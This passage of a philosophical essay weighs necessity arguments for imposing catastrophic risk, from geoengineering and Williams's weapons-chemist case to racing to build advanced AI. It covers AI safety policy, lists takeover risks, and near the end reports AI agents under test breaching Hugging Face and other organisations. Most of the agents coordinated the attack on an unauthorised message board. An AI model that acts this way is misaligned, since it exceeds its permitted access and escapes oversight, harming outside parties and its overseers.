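The research could also make the emergency more likely. Economist Gernot Wagner's book *Geoengineering* discusses the worry that the prospect of a technical remedy will lead to higher emissions, which he calls "mitigation deterrence". Gardiner adds that large projects tend to continue once started because they create institutions whose job is to promote them. The sulphates would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

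Gardiner concludes that the argument is far from decisive and that its conclusion is too narrow. The second objection seems especially important. If people expect to leave their grandchildren such a terrible choice, and could still prevent it, it is strange to conclude only that they should fund research. They should also cut emissions faster, and perhaps set money aside for the people they expect to harm.

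A defender of the research could answer that, whoever is to blame, emissions have not been cut, and people living through a disaster in 2060 will need every available remedy. This is a good reply on behalf of a scientist who has spent her life campaigning for lower emissions, and of people in 2060, who were children or unborn when the damage was done. Those people might be justified in using the sulphates even though earlier governments did wrong in making this necessary.

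It is also a good reply for a low-lying island country that has emitted almost nothing. Some people argue that desperate countries like this would be justified in engineering the climate, and that developed countries should help them by doing the research. Gardiner (2013), in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, finds two versions of this argument inadequate. He also says that asking only whether the desperate would be justified obscures other important moral issues, and one of those is surely how they became desperate. The islanders' innocence may support their own plea, but it cannot excuse a rich country that helped to put them in danger.

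### Letting oneself do harm

The rich country might argue that its past emissions give it *more* reason to act, because it has a special duty to rescue the people it has endangered. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* helps to show how far this duty extends, using an example from the philosopher Jason Hanna. One morning, a woman poisons a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. If she does not warn him, she lets herself do harm, because her silence allows her earlier act to become a killing.

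Suppose she has time either to warn him or to save two strangers from drowning. Most people think she must warn him. Suppose instead that two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think she must not do it. Her reason to stop her own earlier act from killing someone therefore seems stronger than an ordinary reason to rescue, but weaker than her reason not to kill.

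Unruh explains this by the special obligations that people have to those they have wronged. She thinks they also have such obligations to those they can foresee wronging. For example, someone who tends to drive home drunk ought to book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere. She applies the same reasoning to governments and companies, since these can last long enough to be responsible for what they did decades ago. On her view, a government that paid for coal-fired power stations and takes no action on climate change fifty years later lets itself do harm, even if its ministers have all changed. It cannot meet its obligations just by adding no further emissions.

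If this is right, rich countries have an especially strong reason to cut their emissions and to pay for protections such as sea walls. But suppose the sulphates would cause a drought in countries that climate change would not have harmed. A government that released them would be like the woman driving over the stranger. Having created the first danger would give it no extra permission to create the second, so it would still need a full lesser-evil justification.

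It is less clear how much weight the special obligation should have. Unruh considers a woman who is 75% sure that she put arsenic rather than sugar in the tea. Five people will drink it, and five strangers elsewhere have certainly swallowed arsenic. She can go to the teapot and expect to save 3.75 people, or go to the strangers and save five. Unruh reports the intuition that she may still go to the teapot, but admits that this could reflect an indefensible wish to keep her own hands clean. Unruh answers that the woman owes something to the people she has wronged. That is fairly persuasive when the numbers are close, but it would be very hard to defend letting a thousand strangers die to warn one man.

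### George and the keener chemist

People who admit they are contributing to a danger sometimes say it makes no difference, because someone else would do the same. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams made this argument hard to dismiss with the case of George, who has just taken his doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

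Someone who judges acts only by their outcomes will probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what *he* does. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments that make his life his own. Williams called it an attack on George's integrity to expect him to set that commitment aside whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

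Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. He points out that if the excuse works for a weapons scientist, it seems to work for a hired killer or a police torturer too, because somebody can always be found to take the job. Few people would accept it from a torturer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if moral decisions depend mainly on consequences.

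The disagreement is easier to assess if we separate three claims:

- **My act changes nothing.** Someone else would do the same thing, at the same time and just as well.
- **My act makes things better than my rival's would.** He would do it faster, or with less care.
- **My act speeds everyone up.** Others will work harder, or join in, because I have. This is usually the critic's claim.

### What each claim needs

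To show that his act changes nothing, George needs evidence that a replacement is ready, willing and equally able. Suppose twenty chemists, including him, could do the job and each decides independently. If each of the others has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all nineteen refuse is about one in 500,000, so George's refusal will almost certainly make no difference. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all nineteen refuse rises to about 14%. The claim that someone else would do it anyway is therefore weakest in a profession where refusing is already common.

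A contribution described as "nothing" may also just be small. In one of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's bowl of beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. Likewise, a company that adds a thousandth to a shared danger still contributes to it.

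Even if others would impose the risk anyway, that does not make imposing it necessary, because an act that makes no difference to the outcome does not prevent any harm. The Manhattan Project carried on after Rotblat left, so he might truthfully have said that staying would make no difference, but that would not have given him a reason to stay.

The claim to be better than a rival has the right form for a necessity plea, because it identifies an evil that the act would reduce. But to rely on it, George needs to know what his rival is like, and the older chemist is not a neutral source. George also needs to know that taking the job will keep the rival out of the field. If another weapons laboratory hires the rival a month later, George has added a chemist to the field instead of replacing one.

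George also has to be sure that he will remain the more careful of the two chemists. Glover imagines a scientist who takes such a job intending to do just enough work to avoid dismissal. The scientist would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the habit of lying out of the rest of his life. A chemist less willing to deceive might come to enjoy the work. George's confidence that he will stay careful is therefore weak evidence that he will, and how he behaved under pressure from earlier employers would be better evidence.

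Glover adds that refusing can have good effects. George might find more useful research, which the keener man would have been less likely to look for. His refusal on principle might make his colleagues a little more reluctant to do such work, and he could campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects are not always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody and find nothing better to do, and George is close to that position.

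Glover's account of spirals is more useful for deciding whether an act speeds everyone up. When some people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so still fewer people buy it. Similarly, entering a race can make others speed up. Suppose one country is developing a dangerous weapon, with a 10% chance of a catastrophic accident. A second country, sure that it will be more careful, starts its own programme, with a 6% chance of an accident. The first country then hurries, and its chance rises to 12%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident has risen from 10% to about 17%, even though the second country was right that it would be more careful.

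The newcomer's entry would have helped only if it had made the first country slow down or stop. To find out, one would have to check whether rivals responded to earlier entrants by raising their budgets, bringing forward their deadlines or cutting their tests, since the newcomer's own safety record would not show how rivals reacted.

### Whether everyone can say it at once

Suppose five competitors are developing the same dangerous technology, and each sincerely says it must continue because it is the most careful. At least four of them are wrong. If each says only that it is more careful than the average of the others, as many as four could be right, if the fifth is reckless enough. So the argument may be sound for some of those who use it, but because all five are equally confident, we can't tell which ones from their confidence.

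All five competitors can be right that quitting alone would change nothing. But each assumes the other four will continue, and if they all quit, the danger would disappear. George's keen rival would build weapons whatever anyone else did. If all five are reluctant, and each continues only because it expects the others to, none of them is like him, and they are in a security dilemma.

Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, explains why it often does not help to ask what would happen if everybody acted this way. If we describe the act fully, as taking a job that somebody equally qualified would otherwise take, the answer is still that it makes no difference. If we leave out what others would do, we may get dangerous advice. A state facing a hostile nuclear power might conclude that it should disarm, since the world would be safer if everyone did, and then be destroyed because it alone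 disarmed.

It is better to ask the five competitors whether they would stop if the others did. Those who are sincere should say yes and help work out an agreement that lets each check that the others are complying. They may have good reasons to distrust a particular proposal, but if a competitor opposes every such agreement, it is reasonable to doubt that it continues because of what the others are doing. Companies building advanced AI often argue that others would build it anyway, and they can be asked the same question.

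### Clean hands

Defenders of the argument have a serious reply to people who refuse. Suppose George turns the job down, the keener man takes it, and a new nerve agent is ready two years sooner than it would have been with George. In those two years, an army uses it to kill thousands of people. George did not help make the weapon, but those people might have lived if he had taken the job, and they would surely have preferred him to take it. If he refused mainly to avoid doing wrong himself, he seems to have put his own record before their lives. Unruh quotes the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who makes a similar complaint about people who care more about their own violations of rights than about everyone else's. Persson calls this "repulsive moral self-indulgence".

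Williams answered this charge in a later essay. He thought it applied to someone preoccupied with a flattering picture of himself, but he argued that a person can refuse to do something without thinking about himself at all. George may be thinking only of what a nerve agent does to people. In that case he is not being vain, but his motive does not help the people whom the keener man's work will kill.

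The reply therefore succeeds if the facts are as the older chemist describes them. If George has good evidence that he would keep the keener man out, slow the work down and draw nobody else in, he may take the job, and perhaps he should. He would then have to keep checking that this was still true, and leave if it wasn't. He should also be suspicious of the argument because it supports his taking a salary he badly needs. George would be filling a post that already exists, whereas someone who founds a second laboratory because he distrusts the people running the first is not keeping anyone out of a job. The founder has only added another laboratory until he can show that the first will slow down because of him.

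## Racing to build advanced AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has tried to show that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, so that its rivals will compete on safety.

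Amodei acknowledges that AI is dangerous, and the risks he lists include losing control of AI systems and terrorists using them to make biological weapons. Many people who want their own country or company to race accept that racing could end in catastrophe but argue that holding back would be worse. That is a necessity claim, and nearly everyone on earth would bear the risk if it is mistaken.

### A rival with decisive power

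American officials usually make the argument about China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from that September.

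In a 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He was applying the language of supreme emergency to a weapon that nobody had yet.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race:

1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power to dominate the world.
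3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so the sooner it arrives the better. They also doubt that slowing down would make AGI safer, because researchers learn to control advanced systems by studying them, and may later use them as research assistants.

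Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly ask whether racing serves a country's own interests. A country that pleads necessity to justify endangering everybody needs to argue that its victory would be much better for the world, not only for itself.

### A careful company at the front

A company can argue for racing without mentioning China. Anthropic's earlier safety policy stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

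The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the danger depends on what all AI developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor, a news website, reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

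*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, mentions another reason. Under the old policy, declaring a model dangerous would trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a fair criticism, but a company could also address the problem by letting outsiders decide when a model is dangerous.

Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post notes that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the old text contained a plain, unconditional commitment, and that making it conditional was a "massive" change. The commenter seems right about the size of the change, but whether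 it was a mistake depends on whether pausing alone would have let worse developers set the pace.

The last section suggested asking a competitor whether it would stop if the others did. Anthropic gives a fairly good answer, saying it will follow the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. But if every company waits until it is confident about the others, they may all wait forever, so somebody has to make the companies' conduct easier to check.

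In September, Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, to check whether it was following its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman then said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A company that only wanted an excuse to continue would be unlikely to offer such access.

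It is harder to accept that Anthropic was merely keeping up with less careful developers. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by then the company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch them. If so, these two set the pace, and if one slows down, a reckless developer will not necessarily take the lead. Each can still fear the other, but both chief executives had just said publicly that they wanted to go more slowly.

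### The assumptions about the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the second and fourth assumptions. They do not dispute that AGI may come soon, or that a hostile country able to dominate the world would be a grave threat.

AI progress may be gradual, whereas people who think AGI will bring world domination seem to imagine a threshold beyond which its owner is unbeatable. If AI capability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep. Experts usually place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level five would reliably keep out a capable state determined to steal a model. A rival that could not steal one might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

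Supporters of racing can answer that AI systems may soon design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, so that a small lead quickly becomes enormous. This is possible, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are also most likely to lose control of AI when progress is that fast. If no one controls the AI, it gives no country a decisive advantage.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If his doubts are sound, domination is less likely but still possible, and a supporter of racing may think that even a small chance is intolerable. If leads are small and short-lived, a country also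 gives up less by slowing down, because it can probably make up six months lost to safety testing.

On the fourth assumption, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race between states had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies made many models free to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it far from clear that China was racing. They noted that the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which would be odd if it believed its survival depended on staying ahead.

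China's public conduct is weak evidence about any secret programme, since states can hide such work, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. Still, whoever pleads necessity has the burden of proof. The AI companies are plainly racing one another for customers and investors, but losing that race would reduce a company's market share without enslaving anyone.

### When racing pays

Someone who grants all four assumptions must still ask how the rival will respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with scores that represent the case for racing, then revise two of them. The table gives one country's score for each outcome.

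| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original scores, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because it is so dangerous, and the score for racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

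This is true only in a strict sense. In the revised table, if the rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse, so a country that treats its rival's choice as fixed but isn't sure what it will be should still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument works much better when the country's choice affects its rival's. If racing makes the rival certain to race too, racing scores 1. Holding back scores 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so it has the higher average score whenever the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds. They mean the scores mainly as a ranking, so the exact fraction matters less than the reasoning.

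They also suggest in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's domination. If a mutual race carries a serious risk of extinction, it might deserve a score below 0, in which case the country should hold back even if its rival is certain to race. They leave this question open.

### What a race does to safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if the event would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. They describe five:

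- AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human values and take power.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand control to AI because anyone who refuses falls behind.

Companies often promise to solve "alignment", which means making AI systems act as their designers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this would directly remove only the danger that AI systems themselves seize power. A dictator could still use perfectly obedient AI to do harm. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and new habits, which take time however capable AI becomes.

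A race also weakens technical safety research. If development goes twice as fast, scientists have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And if they find that a model is dangerous, they may be unable to do anything about it if the company or country developing it will not stop.

Amodei's essay supports this. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His view is hard to reconcile with the claim that slowing down does little for safety because researchers need more advanced systems to study. It is also unusually good evidence, because he would profit from going faster.

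Rendall and colleagues add that a race could make nuclear war more likely. AI might help a country find its enemy's submarines, or seem able to, and frightened leaders might then fire first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could overcome the countermeasures against such an attack. Even if he is right, leaders who wrongly feared such an attack could be just as likely to start a war.

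Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control was itself a reason to race. A country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country level with its rival could not. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the leader would want to use its lead this way, and that China would wait while the United States became unbeatable. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator take power inside the United States.

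Their objections are strong, but a more modest version of the argument is that a country that already has a lead could use some of it now to slow down. Amodei asked for roughly this in September. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks the size of the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. But the case for using a lead this way doesn't justify making it as large as possible.

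### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Arguments about a race can also change how much danger people are asked to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) contrasts today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr supported the bombing of Japan and lived through an arms race with the Soviet Union, but he still thought that an engineer's job in a democracy was to measure a risk and that the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it.

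Starr proposed that a nuclear power station should expose nobody to more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year, which he took to be roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. If racing to build AI carried a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, each person would face a risk of about 1% a year, a hundred times Starr's limit. Even a 5% chance over the same period would be about fifty times the limit.

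A defender of racing may argue that Starr's limit applies to electricity, which people can get in other ways, but not to national survival. This argument worries Khlaaf and Myers West because once someone invokes an arms race, ordinary limits start to seem dispensable, and the companies that profit from the technology end up deciding how much risk everyone should bear.

They also think that lower safety standards may make the country less secure. If an army adopts AI that has not passed the usual safety tests, the AI may make deadly mistakes or let an enemy break into the army's systems. This objection is effective because even people who put the country's security first have reason to doubt that racing protects it.

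Khlaaf and Myers West consider talk of "existential" risk speculative and see it as another excuse for lowering standards. They disagree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider human extinction one of the main reasons not to race. But both pairs can object to the same decision, because a company that stands to gain from going ahead should not be the one to judge that the danger is small enough, whether that danger is a faulty weapon or human extinction.

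### A worked comparison

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate what the two sides must disagree about. Suppose that if a country holds back, there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 30% chance that a rival comes to dominate the world. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 10% and cuts the chance of a rival's dominance to 15%.

Racing therefore raises the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points and lowers the probability of domination by fifteen. Let C be the badness of catastrophe and D the badness of domination. On expected loss alone, racing is better only if 0.15D is greater than 0.05C, so domination has to be more than a third as bad as catastrophe. If imposed harm gets a multiplier of 5, 0.15D must be greater than 0.25C, so domination has to be more than about 1.7 times as bad as catastrophe.

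Whether domination would be worse than the catastrophe depends on what the catastrophe is. If it kills 100 million people and the rest recover, a tyranny that oppresses billions for centuries might well be worse. If it kills everyone, few people will think domination is 1.7 times as bad, though some may think it is more than a third as bad. So two people could accept every probability here and still disagree about racing, because only one of them gives extra weight to imposed harm.

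Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials may reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Someone may sincerely prefer death to life under a foreign dictator, but that preference does not by itself justify making the same choice for people in other countries, or for children who might live to see the dictator fall.

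The comparison also assumes that the rival will not react and that the only alternative is to hold back alone. The next table changes these assumptions. In the second row, the rival speeds up in response, so racing reduces the chance of domination by the rival only to 25%. In the third row, both countries could agree to slow down and check on each other, leaving a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of domination.

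| Comparison | How bad domination must be for racing to win | If imposed harm counts five times |
|---|---|---|
| Racing against holding back alone | More than a third as bad as catastrophe | About 1.7 times as bad |
| The same, but the rival speeds up | More than equally bad | 5 times as bad |
| Racing against an agreed slowdown | 1.4 times as bad | 7 times as bad |

Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. It rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei is surely right that a 10% risk would not be fixed, but this makes the demands on a racer stricter. If better safeguards would lower the risk to 7%, the racer cannot claim that the other three percentage points are necessary to stop a rival.

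Someone in Brazil might make a different complaint. Suppose that racing doubles her chance of dying in a catastrophe, cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 30% to 15%, and raises the chance of American domination from 10% to 25%. Her chance of living under a foreign power is still 40%. An American official could reply that she would be much freer under American power. She might agree, but she could fairly ask what would stop a country with that much power from taking her freedom away later.

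### The conditions of necessity

Besides being proportionate, racing has to meet the other conditions that lawyers attach to necessity, starting with a grave and imminent peril.

Domination by a hostile state would be grave enough to support a plea of necessity, but its imminence is much harder to establish. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for. A likely peril would not have met the standard in the Danube case.

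As with nuclear weapons, a defender of racing can argue that it will be too late to act once the danger is imminent. A country years behind could not catch up in a few months if its rival's AI were improving itself. This is a good reason to prepare, for example by protecting models from theft and keeping skilled researchers. It is a weaker reason to race at full speed now, particularly when speed is part of what makes the technology dangerous.

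Racers have the most trouble meeting the condition that there is no alternative, because Amodei has described one. Besides the evaluators, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he then wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He would keep China from overtaking by restricting its access to advanced chips and stopping theft of American models. This plan may have faults, but it is meant to protect the lead without going as fast as possible.

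The proposal for joint restraint may not work. Trump refused to slow down, and Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. That reaction is understandable, since the proposal comes with a blockade on chips, and it illustrates the security dilemma. But a government that has itself rejected restraint can hardly excuse racing on the grounds that nobody would agree to slow down.

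A company can more easily claim to have tried the alternatives than a government can, because a company has no power to negotiate a treaty. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support. A company that has asked for this support and been refused, and has given evaluators access, may honestly say that it has tried the alternatives within its power. It cannot honestly say so if it lobbies against regulation on the grounds that China might get ahead.

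Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements, with inspections to detect cheating and penalties such as economic sanctions to discourage it. They point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to monitor. An agreement might therefore only delay the danger, but that would still give scientists the extra time that Amodei thinks so valuable.

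States could also deter each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, by hacking it or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study, but fear it could escalate into nuclear war. If projects became too secure to hack, states would have only missiles left, and a government might fire them because it wrongly believed a rival was secretly training a more powerful system. Deterrence needs its own justification, since it too endangers people outside the dispute.

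Publishing what a country learns about controlling AI is a much safer measure, and it doesn't need anybody's agreement. Rendall and colleagues suggest it because no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI. They compare it to the United States telling the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that keeps such discoveries secret to protect its lead is not choosing the least harmful means of protecting itself.

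Racing must also be likely to work. The racer has to gain a lead large enough to matter, keep the system from being stolen, keep it under control, and do all this before a rival attacks. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 24%. The real probabilities are unknown, but a racer who discusses only the lead ignores most of what could go wrong.

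### Prior fault and the people outside

Countries that race to build advanced AI may create the emergency they then cite to justify racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if Americans declare a race inevitable, China may conclude that it has to join. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who found that people connected with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is rushing to build superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from it. Some of these people may sincerely believe the story, just as many people in earlier arms races sincerely misjudged their rivals.

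If China starts racing, the United States will face a real danger, no matter who caused it. Like Robinson's driver, Americans could still defend themselves, but they would have to answer for helping to start the race. The same applies to a company that enters the field because it distrusts its rivals, speeds them up, and then cites their speed as its reason for continuing.

The last condition limits whom one may harm. The race has already done some small-scale harm to people outside it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its own models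 had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Hugging Face was not a competitor in the race and had not agreed to take part in the test. The company can seek compensation, and the breach was far from catastrophic, so it does not show that a later system will kill anyone. It is better evidence about the people in charge, because two leading developers, one of which presents itself as the careful alternative, wrongly believed they had contained their systems. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down, and warned that more powerful agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

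OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a new danger rather than redirecting an existing one, so neither can use the defence of the bystander who diverts the trolley. Either could argue that a rival's AI might have caused more harm, but it would need evidence about the rival to support this replaceability argument.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to protect people from catastrophic risks. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. They admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and no treaty explicitly applies it to human extinction by AI. A government could also use the principle to defend racing, since lasting domination by a rival might be irreversible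 too.

Even then, precaution gives a government reason to prefer measures that reduce both dangers, such as better security against theft, shared safety research and a slowdown that each side can verify. A government that has tried these and found that its rival will not cooperate has a stronger case for building advanced AI itself. It would still owe the woman in Brazil an explanation of why the project leaves her safer, and unlike the driver at the canal bridge, it has not asked her whether she accepts the risk.
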